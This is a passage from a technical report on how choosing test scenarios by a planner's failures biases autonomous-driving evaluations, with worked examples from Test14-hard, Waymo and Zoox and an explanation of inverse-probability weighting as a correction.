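| UrbanDriver | 63.27 → 51.54 | 11.73 | 61.02 → 49.07 | 11.95 |
| Log replay | 94.03 → 85.96 | 8.07 | 75.86 → 68.80 | 7.06 |

Every planner drops, so the filter did find scenarios that are harder in general. The difference between two planners' drops shows whether it also changed their comparison:

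drop of A − drop of B = (A's lead over B on the random set) − (A's lead over B on the hard set).

In non-reactive simulation, PDM-Closed's score drops 24.98 points from the random set to the hard set and PlanTF's drops 13.80, a difference of 11.18. PDM-Closed leads PlanTF by 3.57 points on the random set but trails it by 7.61 on the hard set, so the filter reversed their order.

PDM-Closed has the largest non-reactive drop. PDM-Hybrid, which adds a learned correction to PDM-Closed, drops almost as much and is in effect a second source policy. The other seven planners drop 15.2 points on average, 9.8 fewer than PDM-Closed.

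In reactive simulation, the pattern is much weaker. PDM-Open, the learned part of PDM-Hybrid on its own, drops 21.40 points and PlanTF drops 18.89, both more than PDM-Closed's 16.46. PDM-Closed's lead over PlanTF therefore grows from 11.05 points to 13.48. The average drop for the same seven planners is 14.3 points, 2.2 less than PDM-Closed's.

Cheng and colleagues do not say which mode they used to pick the 20 worst scenarios. The table would make sense if they used replayed traffic. PDM-Closed's reactive score would then come from runs that were not used in the selection. Other vehicles would behave differently in those runs, and some of the planner's failures would not recur.

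### Reading the drops

Chance could explain some of these differences. With 280 scenarios and scores between 0 and 100, the standard error of one average is at most about 3 points. The standard error of the difference between two planners' drops could reach roughly 5 points, but would be smaller if the planners tend to struggle in the same scenarios. Chance could therefore explain the 2.4-point difference between PDM-Closed and PlanTF in reactive simulation, but the 11-point difference in non-reactive simulation is too large to be due to chance.

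The comparison also depends on the scale, because PDM-Open can lose at most 57 points in reactive simulation, while PDM-Closed can lose 92. A measure closer to a failure rate is the number of points by which each planner falls short of 100. PDM-Closed's shortfall grows from 9.95 to 34.93 in non-reactive simulation, a factor of 3.5, and by a factor of 3.0 in reactive simulation. PlanTF's shortfall roughly doubles in both modes, and PDM-Open's grows by half or less. By this measure, the filter has the largest effect on PDM-Closed in both modes. The ratio can also distort the comparison, because a planner that already falls 47 points short cannot triple its shortfall.

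The filter kept one scenario in five. If Test14-random represents the whole pool, that fifth accounts for 70% of the points that PDM-Closed loses in non-reactive simulation (0.2 × 34.93 / 9.95), but only 40% of those that PlanTF loses. PDM-Closed would average about 96 on the discarded four-fifths, and PlanTF about 90.

Cheng and colleagues take PlanTF's lead on Test14-hard as a sign that rule-based planners "struggle to generalize in long-tail situations" and that PlanTF generalizes better. However, the set keeps PDM-Closed's 20 worst scenarios out of 100 for each type, so its average is the lowest that any 20 of them could have given in those runs. A planner of equal quality with different weaknesses would score higher on such a set. The direct test would be to build another hard set from PlanTF's 20 worst scenarios of each type and see whether PDM-Closed leads there, but their paper reports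 no such set.

By selecting PDM-Closed's worst scenarios, the filter also selected more scenarios where nuPlan's simulated controller follows the planned path poorly, which lowers other planners' scores too. In non-reactive simulation, replacing perfect tracking with the standard controller lowers the recorded human path's score by 2.60 points on the random set (from 96.63 to 94.03) and by 5.65 points on the hard set. NAVSIM's second filter would remove some scenarios of this kind, but Test14-hard has no such filter.

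Finally, both sets contain equal numbers of all 14 types, so neither the drops nor the Test14-random scores describe ordinary driving.

### Are the hard scenarios hard?

At the start of a run, PDM-Closed fixes the paths that its candidates will follow. It cannot change lanes, so a stationary vehicle in its lane can hold it up indefinitely. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) removes this limitation with RAD, a rule-based planner that extends PDM-Closed. RAD works out new paths at every time step, considers neighbouring lanes and bends rules more readily to get past a blockage. On Test14-hard in reactive simulation, RAD scores 80.53, against 75.19 for PDM-Closed.

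Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many scenarios labelled "hard" only require a planner that can change lanes or recover after leaving its route. If so, Test14-hard largely measures what PDM-Closed cannot do. Their results on Val14, nuPlan's set of more ordinary scenarios, which were not selected for PDM-Closed's failures, are consistent with this. RAD leads PDM-Closed by more than five points on Test14-hard, but the two score about the same on Val14, where RAD scores 92.31 and PDM-Closed scores 92.12 in one table and 93.20 in another.

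The evidence for lane changes in particular is weaker. Ghosh and colleagues added RAD's features to PDM-Closed one at a time on nuPlan scenarios that do not overlap with the benchmark. Replanning the paths raised the score from 92.75 to 93.92, a library of recorded manoeuvres raised it to 94.40, and neighbouring lanes added only 0.11 points, bringing it to 94.51. Neighbouring lanes may matter far more in the scenarios where PDM-Closed gets stuck, but showing this would require repeating the step-by-step test on Test14-hard.

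InterPlan provides stronger support. This benchmark adds obstacles, other road users and new destinations to nuPlan scenarios, and RAD scores 72 on it, compared with 42 for PDM-Closed. InterPlan is difficult because of these additions, not because its scenarios were picked by ranking PDM-Closed's scores, so RAD's abilities help when something blocks the road.

Ghosh and colleagues also report that RAD cuts PDM-Closed's gap to human driving on Test14-hard from 10.77 points to 5.43. The human score they use, 85.96, is Cheng and colleagues' figure for log replay in non-reactive simulation. RAD and PDM-Closed were scored in reactive simulation, where log replay gets 68.80, less than either planner, partly because a recorded path cannot respond to traffic that behaves differently from the recording. The gap is therefore not a like-for-like measure of how much difficulty remains.

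Another research group, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), repeated the filter in *VLMPlanner* without a random set for comparison. For each of the 14 types, they ran a PDM planner on 100 scenarios and again kept the 20 worst. On the resulting set, PDM-Closed scores 33.84 in non-reactive simulation, while PlanTF scores 74.89 and GameFormer 73.99. Only LLM-Assist, which uses a language model when a rule-based planner's trajectory scores too low, scores lower than PDM-Closed (31.79).

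The 41-point gap between PDM-Closed and PlanTF may overstate the filter's effect, because Tang and colleagues also changed the simulation so that each planner plans once, in the first frame, and then follows that plan for eight seconds. This could hurt PDM-Closed especially, since it normally chooses a new trajectory at every time step. Running the same planners under the same rules on 280 random scenarios would show how much of the gap comes from the filter.

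### Failures that do not repeat

Part of a filter's effect can be luck. Suppose a policy fails a scenario in 20% of runs, because the simulator varies the traffic or the sensor noise from run to run. A developer runs the scenario once, sees a failure and adds the scenario to the test set. The recorded failure rate is 100%. If the developer reruns the scenario many times with fresh random seeds, the rate will be about 20%, even though the policy hasn't changed. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases chosen for an extreme result to be less extreme when measured again.

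The effect on a whole set depends on how many failures are repeatable. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 scenarios, a policy always fails 10, fails each of another 100 in 20% of runs, and never fails the rest. Its true failure rate is 3%. A single run of the pool produces about 30 failures, 10 from the first group and 20 from the second. If the filter keeps those 30 scenarios and the policy runs them again, it fails the first 10 again but only about 4 of the other 20. The failure rate on the selected set falls from 100% to about 47% (14 in 30).

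A team that changed its software between the two runs might credit the change with removing half the failures, even if the change did nothing. The team can avoid this mistake by rerunning the old release with fresh seeds alongside the new one, and by excluding the run that selected the scenarios from every reported rate. One fresh run per scenario is enough to estimate the average failure rate over a large set, but it takes several runs to judge whether a failure in a particular scenario is repeatable.

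Fresh seeds do not make the set representative. The 47% is still far above the true rate of 3%, because the selected scenarios really are harder for this policy. If p is a scenario's failure probability for the policy behind the filter, q is its failure probability for a second policy, and E is the average over the pool, the expected rates on the selected set are

- 100% for the first policy in the run that selected the scenarios,
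- E[p²]/E[p] for the first policy in a fresh run,
- E[pq]/E[p] for the second policy.

The drop from the first rate to the second is due to luck. The second rate minus the true rate E[p] is the lasting bias against the policy used to build the filter, which is the covariance error with luck removed. The third rate depends on how much the same scenarios are difficult for both policies. If p and q are unrelated across the pool, the third rate equals E[q], so the second policy's result is unbiased.

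Some simulations have no random seeds to change. A rule-based planner driving among replayed vehicles may do the same thing every time, so a rerun reproduces each failure and seems to confirm it. The developer can instead start the scenario half a second earlier or change the initial speed slightly. If the failure disappears, it depended on a coincidence of timing.

The same caution applies to RAD's gain on Test14-hard. Almost any change to PDM-Closed alters its path slightly, and this alone would turn some failures decided by a few centimetres into passes. Running PDM-Closed itself from slightly altered starting positions would show how many of the 5.34 points a planner could gain without any new ability.

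### Letting every model act as the filter

The driving results all come from filters built on one family of planners, so they cannot separate the effect of being the source policy from the effects of those planners' other peculiarities. A controlled experiment would build a filter from each policy in turn. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran this kind of experiment with 18 language models and four sets of test questions in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*.

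Phang and colleagues used AFLite, an algorithm that removes easy questions. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, using the filtering model's internal representation of each question as input. It removes the questions that enough of the classifiers answer correctly, then repeats the process until few easy questions remain. They built a filtered set with each of the 18 models and then tested all 18 on every set.

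Filtering with stronger models produced question sets that were harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, most models answered 80% to 90% of the unfiltered questions correctly. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

Filtering also hurt the model used as the filter more than it hurt the others. Phang and colleagues ranked the models on the full sets and again on the sets that each model had filtered. Almost every model ranked several places lower on its own filtered set, except the weakest, which could not fall further, and none ranked higher. The tested copy of each model was trained separately from the copy used for filtering, so chance variation in a single training run does not fully explain the drop. The effect extends to closely related models, much as PDM-Hybrid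 shares PDM-Closed's drop.

Noise accounts for some of the changes in rank. When all scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few questions can move a model several places, and a model that starts at the top can only move down. But noise alone would also have moved some of the lower-ranked models up on the sets they filtered. A closer test would compare each model's fall on the set it filtered with its fall on sets filtered by other models of similar strength.

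Stronger filters also kept more of the questions on which human annotators had disagreed about the answer. Some of these questions may be difficult, and others ambiguous or mislabelled. Test14-hard's controller problem is similar, because selecting by failure also selects for defects in the test. Phang and colleagues suggest combining several filtering models to spread the disadvantage, but this would not remove the questionable labels, since every filtering model tended to keep them.

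Phang and colleagues also looked at question sets that people had written to fool a particular model. The effect was in the same direction. RoBERTa-Large, for example, scored clearly below chance on questions written to defeat it. Only two of the targeted models were among the 18, so they draw no firm conclusion from these results.

The experiment dates from 2021, and its models are old and small by current standards, with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They also answer fixed questions, whereas a driving policy's actions change what happens next. The results therefore don't show how many points a planner would lose on its own hard set. They do show that whichever model is used as the filter is put at a disadvantage. The driving studies lack this comparison between filters. A developer with four planners could repeat the design by using each planner to filter a hard set from the same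 pool of scenarios, then running all four planners on every set.

### Filters that treat two policies alike

If a filter built on one policy is unfair to that policy, a natural remedy is to give two policies the same role, though whether this works depends on the rule. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* uses a symmetric rule to select 200 NAVSIM scenes, each of which only one of two policies, ExploreVLA or AutoVLA, passes.

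The set suits the paper's test of how well world models pick the better of the two policies' plans, because no world model's results influenced which scenes went into it. Always picking the better plan would give an average score of 0.959. If the worse plans average between 0 and 0.2, picking at random would give between 0.48 and 0.58. Picking with Vista gives 0.637, and picking with the paper's own model gives 0.783.

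The set is much less suitable for ranking the two policies. Suppose a developer builds such a set from 100 scenes where only the first policy succeeds and 100 where only the second does. Each policy then succeeds in half the scenes, so both averages fall between about 0.48 and 0.58. The developer's choice of equal numbers produces this near tie, and would do so even if one policy were far safer.

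The balancing causes the problem. In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 scenes, A alone fails in 300 and B alone fails in 500, so A's failure rate is two percentage points lower. A random sample of 200 from these 800 scenes would contain about 75 failures by A and 125 by B, correctly favoring A. A balanced sample contains 100 failures by each, so A and B appear to perform equally well.

Another symmetric rule keeps every scenario that either policy failed. In the report's first invented example, A and B each fail 100 scenarios in a pool of 10,000, with 40 in common. The combined set has 160 scenarios, and each policy fails 100 of them, or 62.5%. The two rates are equal, as they should be, and dividing each policy's 100 failures by 10,000 gives the true rate of 1%. The 62.5% rates still come from the runs used to select the scenarios, so the developer should expect them to fall on a rerun.

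The set is fair only to A and B. As with SafeBench's filter, a policy that wasn't used in the selection can look too safe. For example, a third policy that also fails 100 scenarios in the pool, but only 10 of the 160 selected, would have a measured failure rate of 6%. A developer who uses such a set to choose between an established planner and a new one will therefore tend to favour the new one, unless its failures were also used to select the set.

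## Checking whether a learned difficulty score holds for a new policy

Test14-hard takes its scenarios from the failures of one named planner, so readers know which planner's results to doubt. A learned difficulty score is harder to judge because it usually draws on the failures of several policies, and developers apply it to releases that did not exist when they trained it. Scenarios chosen with the score allow a fair comparison of old and new releases only if the score reflects what makes a scenario hard for any policy, not just for the old ones.

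### How Waymo trained a difficulty model

In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) describe a model from the robotaxi company Waymo that scores how difficult a driving scenario is. They use it to choose training data for a planner, but a developer could also use such a score to choose test scenarios. The model's labels come from simulations that Waymo's engineers regularly run as part of ordinary development, in which they test several experimental planners, called development planners, on short segments of recorded driving. A simulation is labelled 1 if the planner was responsible for a collision or near-miss, and 0 otherwise.

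The difficulty model scores a segment from two overhead images, without running a simulation. One image shows the path of the recording vehicle, and the other shows the road and the paths of all other road users. A neural network turns the images into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar segments. The network learned to do this by judging whether two images came from the same segment. A second, smaller network then turns the embedding into a score between 0 and 1.

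Bronstein and colleagues trained the second network on 5,600 simulations with a collision or near-miss and 80,000 without. They had discarded all but a tiny fraction of the uneventful simulations, so failures were far more common in the training data than they really are. The scores are therefore much too high to read as probabilities, averaging about 0.15 on randomly sampled driving. The team deliberately left them uncalibrated because fitting them to such a small true rate was numerically unstable. A developer can use the scores to rank segments, but cannot add them up to estimate a failure rate.

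The network's inputs don't identify which planner produced a label, so it can only learn how often the development planners as a group fail in segments of a given kind. Bronstein and colleagues argue that this averages out the planners' individual quirks and leaves a segment's "inherent, policy-agnostic difficulty". Averaging does dilute a quirk that only one planner has, but the score still reflects weaknesses that all the planners share, and it can't reflect a weakness that only the new policy has. The score also depends on how the recording vehicle drove, because that vehicle's path is one of the inputs.

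### Waymo's test on a different planner

Bronstein and colleagues tested whether the score holds for a planner that learns by imitating recorded driving, which they describe as substantially different from the development planners. They did not retrain the difficulty model, whose data was more than six months older than the new planner's. They ran the planner on 20,000 segments sampled uniformly from the logs and on 10,000 with scores in the top 1%. When they split the uniform sample into tenths by score, the planner's collision rate rose clearly from the lowest tenth to the highest. The planner also left the road or its route more often in high-scoring segments, although the difficulty model's labels had not covered such errors.

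This is good evidence that the score transfers on average. Segments that were hard for the development planners also tended to be hard for the new one, so testing on high-scoring segments would find the new planner's failures faster than random sampling.

The rise in collision rates with the score is weaker evidence that the score is policy-agnostic, because much ordinary driving involves no nearby road users. From a visual check, Bronstein and colleagues estimate that the recording vehicle is the only moving road user in half of their data, and that in another quarter the others may be too far away to matter. Almost any policy will avoid collisions in those scenes, so collision rates would rise with the score even if it measured only how busy the road is. The score does partly measure traffic. For a separate experiment, the team looked for segments with at least eight other vehicles that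 a simulator could control, and found about 30 times as many in the top decile of scores as in the bottom one. They acknowledge that a simple rule for removing empty scenes might replace the model.

Even when collision rates rise with the difficulty score, many failures may lie outside the top decile. If a policy fails in 6% of top-decile scenarios and 1% of all others, the top decile contains only 40% of its failures. Some of the other 60% may be failures that no development planner had, such as drifting off an empty road at a gentle bend. That bend would have a low score, so a set of high-scoring scenarios would leave it out.

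Bronstein and colleagues' results show how comparing planners only on high-scoring segments can mislead. They trained several versions of the new planner, including one trained on only the top-scoring tenth of the data and another trained on a mix of all deciles that gradually shifted toward the hard ones. In the top decile, the hard-only version had much lower rates of collision and of overall failure, which includes leaving the road or route. On the whole random sample, the two versions collided about equally often (1.23% and 1.25% of segments). The hard-only version's overall failure rate was 3.10%, against 2.92% for the gradual version, a gap small enough to be chance. Its worse performance in easy segments had offset its advantage in hard ones.

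The hard-only version would have looked clearly safer in a test on the top decile alone. Training only on high-scoring segments is an extreme case, but a team that spends months fixing failures from a test set of high-scoring segments pushes its software in the same direction.

### A predictor refitted to each policy

In *Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula*, Niu, Xu and colleagues (2023) assume instead that difficulty depends on the vehicle. Their training method, CLIC, fits a new predictor to each version of a policy. In each of ten rounds, CLIC runs the current version on 4,096 random scenarios from a library and trains the predictor on the accidents. It then predicts the accident risk of every scenario in the library, draws 128 with probabilities proportional to that risk, and trains the policy on them.

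Results from the library show how poorly difficulty can transfer to a new policy. It holds 65,494 motorway scenarios in which one to four other vehicles try to cause an accident. The vehicle originally attacked had an accident in 81% of the scenarios, but a new, untrained policy had one in only 38%. An appendix gives almost the reverse for an untrained policy, with accidents in 62%, so one of the two counts is probably mislabelled, but both rates are well below 81%. Niu and colleagues suggest that many scenarios were overfitted to the original vehicle. The attackers replay fixed paths, so they can miss a car that drives differently.

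Refitting can reveal a weakness that a fixed score would miss, because a fixed score selects the same scenarios for every policy. Niu and colleagues took a trained policy and made it less aware of vehicles ahead on its left. For the impaired policy, 27.87% of the scenarios CLIC selected had a vehicle in that position, compared with 17.19% for the intact one. Training with CLIC also raised the share of the library that the policy completed without an accident from 62% to 80%, compared with 75% after training on random scenarios.

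A developer who compares versions on such individual sets will get misleading results, because each version is tested on the scenarios that are worst for it. Suppose version 1 fails half of its runs in each of 400 scenarios in a library of 10,000, and never fails elsewhere. Version 2 does the same in only 100 scenarios. Their true failure rates are 2% and 0.5%. A perfect predictor gives every other scenario a risk of zero, so each version's set contains only scenarios that it fails half the time. Both versions then have a measured failure rate of 50%, and the test doesn't show the fourfold improvement. If version 3 fails 90% of its runs in each of 50 scenarios and never fails elsewhere, its true rate is 0.45%, the lowest of the three, but its measured rate is 90%.

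Niu and colleagues avoided this by saving every version of the policy and the predictor, and testing each policy on the scenarios each predictor selected. Later policies generally did better on the same selection, but each policy generally did worse on later selections because these were harder. If a developer tested each version only on its own selection, the two trends would partly cancel. The first-round policy was an exception and did better on some later selections than on earlier ones. Niu and colleagues attribute this to its low capability, but it may also be because the later selections targeted other versions' weaknesses.

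### Comparing the failures that the score captures

A developer can measure whether a score works equally well for two policies. This requires a random sample of scenarios from the target distribution that were not used to train the score, since the model may have memorized where the old policy failed in its training scenarios. The developer scores every scenario, sorts the sample into deciles by score, runs both policies on the whole sample, and counts each policy's failures in each decile. The developer then compares the policies' capture shares. A policy's capture share is the fraction of its failures that fall in the part of the ranking from which the test set is drawn.

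In this invented example, the test set comes from the top decile. The old release supplied many of the score's labels, and the new release supplied none. The sample has 20,000 scenarios, 2,000 in each decile.

| Score decile | Failures of the old release | Failures of the new release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 7 | 10 | 9 |
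| 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 9 | 23 | 16 |
| 10 (highest) | 130 | 63 |
| All | 200 | 140 |
| Capture share of decile 10 | 65% | 45% |

Both columns rise with the score, so the new release would pass the kind of test that Bronstein and colleagues ran. But its capture share is lower, with a 95% interval of 37% to 53%, compared with 58% to 71% for the old release. The difference is 20 percentage points, with an interval of about 9 to 31 points if the analyst treats the two sets of failures as independent. They are not independent because both releases ran the same scenarios, and a failure common to both moves both capture shares in the same direction. Resampling whole scenarios, keeping both releases' results together, accounts for this and gives a narrower interval.

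The capture shares show how far the test set distorts the comparison. If a test set contains a fraction q of all scenarios and captures a share c of a policy's failures, the policy's measured failure rate is its true rate multiplied by c/q. Both releases have the same q, so it cancels:

measured rate of new / measured rate of old = (true rate of new / true rate of old) × (c_new / c_old).

In the example, the true failure rate falls by 30%, from 1% for the old release to 0.7% for the new one. The top decile captures 65% of the old release's failures but only 45% of the new one's, which multiplies the ratio of new to old failure rates by 0.45/0.65, or 0.69. The failure rate in the top decile therefore falls by 52%, from 6.5% to 3.15%. With the same capture shares, a new release that failed 40% more often than the old one would still look slightly safer in the top decile.

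The capture share can fall even if the new release has no new faults, because engineers tend to repair the failures they have seen, which are mostly high-scoring ones. The failure counts outside the top decile help to distinguish the effect of repairs from new faults. They barely change overall (70 and 77), but in the lower half of the ranking they roughly double, from 16 to 33. If the two releases were equally likely to fail there, a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in fifty. Repairs to high-scoring failures cannot explain this increase, so the engineers should look at what those 33 scenarios have in common. Whether the share fell because of repairs or new faults, the test set exaggerates the improvement.

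Similar capture shares are reassuring only if there are enough failures to measure them precisely. At the Zoox pool's collision rate, 20,000 random scenarios would produce about 33 collisions, and the interval around a capture share of 65% would extend about 16 points either way. Counting near-misses as failures narrows the interval, but the result then applies to near-misses, which the score may rank better or worse than collisions.

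### Transfer between two lane-keeping models

In the doctoral thesis *Testing Deep Learning Systems* (University of Milano-Bicocca, academic year 2025/2026), Ali ran a similar check on two neural networks that keep a simulated car in its lane. DAVE-2 computes a steering angle from a single camera image, while Chauffeur also uses earlier ones. The thesis's selection method, also presented in *Coverage-Guided Road Selection and Prioritization for Efficient Testing in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Ali, Stocco and colleagues, 2026), groups stretches of road by their shape and by how a driving model behaved on them. It keeps the roads that contain a representative of each group, about a tenth of the total. Either network can supply the behaviour and so serve as the source policy.

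Across 36 batches of roads, selection based on DAVE-2's own behaviour kept an average of 78.2% of DAVE-2's failures, while selection based on Chauffeur's behaviour kept 70.3%. The gap was smaller for Chauffeur's failures, where selection based on its own behaviour kept 78.4% and selection based on DAVE-2's kept 74.2%. The thesis's detailed table does not reproduce these averages, and it repeats the results of five batches. Its counts add up to the following totals once the repeats are removed.

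| Roads | DAVE-2 failures | Chauffeur failures | Chauffeur's excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 280 | 316 | 13% |
| Selected using DAVE-2's behaviour | 198 (71%) | 203 (64%) | 3% |
| Selected using Chauffeur's behaviour | 191 (68%) | 219 (69%) | 15% |

Transfer was strong. Each selection captured about two-thirds of the other network's failures, whereas a random tenth of the roads would have captured about a tenth. Transfer was also slightly unequal, in the expected direction. Chauffeur fails 13% more often than DAVE-2 on all roads, but only 3% more often on the roads selected using DAVE-2's behaviour. That shift is based on about 20 failures and, given the errors in the table, is only weak evidence.

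The two networks often failed on different roads. On average, Chauffeur failed on 42% of the roads where DAVE-2 failed, and DAVE-2 failed on 38% of the roads where Chauffeur failed. The selections transferred better than this overlap would suggest, probably because they depend heavily on road shape, which is the same for both networks. Ali finds that road shape influences the grouping most. A selector that relied more on one network's behaviour might transfer less well.

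Ali also acknowledges that the method is circular, since it observes a network's behaviour on the same roads where it then counts that network's failures. The figures for a network's own selection therefore do not predict how the selection would work for a later release. The figures for the other network are closer to that situation, but both are lane-keeping networks that learned from human driving, and they were tested in one simulator. A policy that has to negotiate with other traffic can differ from its predecessors in many more ways.

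### New policies that are better than the old ones

Developers hope that a new release will be better than every policy whose results were used to learn the difficulty score. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied this situation for language and image models in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They collected the complete results of at least 84 models on each of 19 benchmarks, then compared 11 methods for estimating a model's score on a whole benchmark from only 50 of its questions. Most of the methods use the results of other models, called source models, to choose the 50 questions, to predict the full score from the answers, or both.

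When the source models and the models under test came from the same random mix, the best method missed the true score by 2.7 percentage points on average. Averaging 50 random questions missed it by 4.8. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt then used the weakest half of the models as sources and tested the strongest 30%. The error of the random average hardly changed, at 4.6 points, but the error of the method that had been best rose to 12.8.

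Most of that damage came from predicting the full score, not from choosing the questions. A method that used the source models only to choose and weight questions had an error of 5.6 points, about a fifth worse than random sampling. The only method that still beat the random average, with an error of 4.0 points, drew its questions at random and used the source models only to reduce noise. For driving, these results suggest particular caution when a developer uses old releases' results to convert a new release's results on a selected set into an overall failure rate.

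These numbers will not apply directly to driving. The benchmarks measure how often a model answers correctly, while driving-safety tests measure how often a rare failure occurs, and 50 random driving scenarios would usually contain no failure for a policy that fails 1% of the time. But the cause of the errors applies to driving too. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found that, for nearly every method except random sampling, the error tended to grow as the tested model became less similar to the source models.

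They measure similarity by how often two models are right or wrong on the same questions, corrected for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Correcting for chance agreement matters a great deal when failures are rare. Policies A and B from the report's first invented example each fail 100 of 10,000 scenarios, 40 of them in common. They agree in 98.8% of scenarios, but two unrelated policies with the same failure rates would agree in 98.02%, so the similarity is only 0.39 on a scale where 1 means identical results. A developer can calculate this similarity for each source policy from the runs already made for the capture check. If it is lower than it was for earlier releases, the developer has reason to distrust capture shares measured on those releases. The similarity does not show where in the ranking the new failures lie, so it cannot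 replace the count by decile.

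## Sampling with known probabilities and weighting the results

A difficulty score that misses many of a new policy's failures can still help to choose test scenarios, provided the developer uses it to set sampling rates and not as a cut-off. High-scoring scenarios then enter the test often and low-scoring ones seldom, and each result counts in proportion to the number of scenarios it stands for. The correction works for any policy, including one that had no part in training the score, if the developer fixes the sampling rates before the test begins. (Rates that react to results during the test need further corrections.)

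### The inverse-probability estimate

Take a pool of N scenarios. Let L_i be 1 if the policy fails scenario i and 0 if it passes, and let s_i be the scenario's inclusion probability. The developer runs the policy on the selected scenarios only, and divides each loss by the inclusion probability:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ L_i / s_i, summed over the selected scenarios.

A failure in a scenario that had one chance in 36 of selection therefore counts as 36 failures.

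To see why this is unbiased, let I_i be 1 if the draw selects scenario i and 0 otherwise. The sum over the selected scenarios equals the sum of I_i L_i / s_i over the whole pool. Over repeated draws, I_i averages to the inclusion probability s_i, which cancels the s_i in the denominator whichever scenarios the policy fails. The sum therefore averages to Σ L_i, the true number of failures.

Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) applies it to image classifiers, where the expensive step is labelling an image rather than simulating a drive.

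Source policies do not appear in the derivation, but every scenario must have a positive inclusion probability. Strictly, only the scenarios that the policy fails need one, but nobody knows before the test which those are. The developer must also have recorded the probabilities. If an engineer adds a scenario because it looks interesting, its selection probability is unknown, so it belongs in a separate debugging set.

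Discarding runs can also bias the estimate. Suppose the simulator crashes on some crowded junctions and the team discards those runs. Crowded junctions then have lower inclusion probabilities than the recorded ones, so the estimate is too low if the policy tends to fail there.

When a generator creates the scenarios instead of drawing them from a list, each scenario x gets the weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of x in ordinary traffic and q(x) is the probability that the generator produces it. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

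### Dividing by the total weight

Sometimes a developer knows only relative probabilities, for example that the draw favoured night scenes three to one. The self-normalised estimate needs no more than that. Write w_i for the weight, which is proportional to 1/s_i, and divide by the sum of the weights:

estimated failure rate = Σ w_i L_i / Σ w_i.

This estimate is slightly biased, but the bias quickly vanishes as the sample grows, according to Elvira (2018). One advantage is that the estimated failure and pass rates add up to 100%, which the inverse-probability estimate does not guarantee.

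When failures are rare, however, the self-normalised estimate can be much less accurate than the inverse-probability estimate. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, estimated a probability of 1% from 40 draws concentrated around the rare event. The self-normalised estimate's mean squared error was about 60 times that of the inverse-probability estimate, and larger than that of a plain random sample. This happens because passes contribute nothing to the inverse-probability estimate but enter the denominator of the self-normalised one, where a few passes with large weights can change the result. When a tenth of the draws came from the target distribution, the factor of 60 fell to about three.

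### Strata

In practice it is simplest to set inclusion probabilities for groups of scenarios. The developer divides the pool into strata, and from the N_h scenarios in stratum h draws n_h at random. Every scenario in the stratum has the inclusion probability n_h/N_h and the weight N_h/n_h. If the policy fails f_h of the tested scenarios, then

estimated failures in the pool = Σ (N_h/n_h) × f_h, summed over the strata.

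With fixed numbers of draws, the weights always add up to N, so the self-normalised and inverse-probability estimates are identical.

The draw within each stratum has to be random. A developer who tests the highest-scoring scenarios in each stratum can still apply the formula, but each stratum then adds a covariance error to the result.

Bronstein and colleagues divided their training data into ten equal buckets by difficulty score and gave each bucket its own sampling rate. A developer can use such buckets as strata for testing. The buckets depend only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't matter that the scores are uncalibrated. They also suit very large pools, since the software can read from ten queues instead of looking up individual segments.

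### How Zoox samples its driving logs

Zoox's method, which Farid and colleagues call DICE (Difficulty-based Importance sampling on Clustered Embeddings), uses many more strata. It starts with a neural network trained on 14 million ten-second snippets of driving to reconstruct scenes from partly hidden inputs. This network produces an embedding of 64 numbers for each scenario, and a second network produces the difficulty score.

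DICE appends the score to the embedding and groups scenarios with similar combined vectors, so each cluster is fairly uniform in behaviour and difficulty. In clusters the team inspected, the vehicle was waiting for a pedestrian during a left turn, steering around double-parked cars, or driving straight with nobody else moving nearby.

Each cluster then receives a sampling weight:

sampling weight = K0 + mean difficulty of the cluster.

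Farid and colleagues call this an importance weight, but it sets how often DICE draws from a cluster and is not the factor that corrects the results. The constant K0 limits the influence of the score. With K0 = 1, DICE is at most twice as likely to pick the hardest cluster as the easiest, because difficulty lies between 0 and 1. With a very large K0, DICE is equally likely to pick any cluster.

DICE repeatedly picks a cluster according to these weights and then an untested scenario from that cluster, until the budget runs out. After simulation, the developer divides the collisions in each cluster by the fraction of the cluster that was tested and adds up the results.

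The size of a cluster can affect this correction more than its difficulty does. Suppose DICE draws 100 scenarios from a cluster of 200 and 100 from a cluster of 20,000. Each collision then counts as 2 collisions in the first cluster and 200 in the second, even if the two clusters are equally difficult.

Zoox's scores, like Waymo's, are much too high to be read as collision probabilities, because half of the 80,000 snippets used to train the second network ended in a collision. This doesn't harm the estimate, because the correction uses the tested fraction, not the score.

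The number of draws from each cluster is partly random, so the developer has to scale each cluster's results using the fraction actually tested. Farid and colleagues say this scaling assumes each sample is representative of its cluster. Random draws make that true on average, provided every cluster receives at least one, but an estimate from three draws can still be far off.

### What the Zoox test measured

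Farid and colleagues tested DICE on their pool of 800,000 re-simulated scenarios, which included 1,300 collisions. They had not trained the difficulty network on any of these scenarios, to imitate the first test of a new software version. They compared four ways to choose a smaller set of scenarios from the pool: random sampling, equal sampling of clusters, DICE, and taking the highest-scoring scenarios first.

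Testing the highest-scoring scenarios first found the most collisions but missed 8% of the clusters that the team had formed from embeddings alone. Weighting cannot correct this because an untested cluster has no results to scale up. DICE sampled every cluster well.

The comparison measures the share of the 1,300 collisions that each scheme found, not how far the scaled-up rate typically differs from the true rate of 0.16%. Zoox has every outcome on file, so it could measure this difference without further simulation by drawing many DICE samples from those results and comparing each estimate with the true rate.

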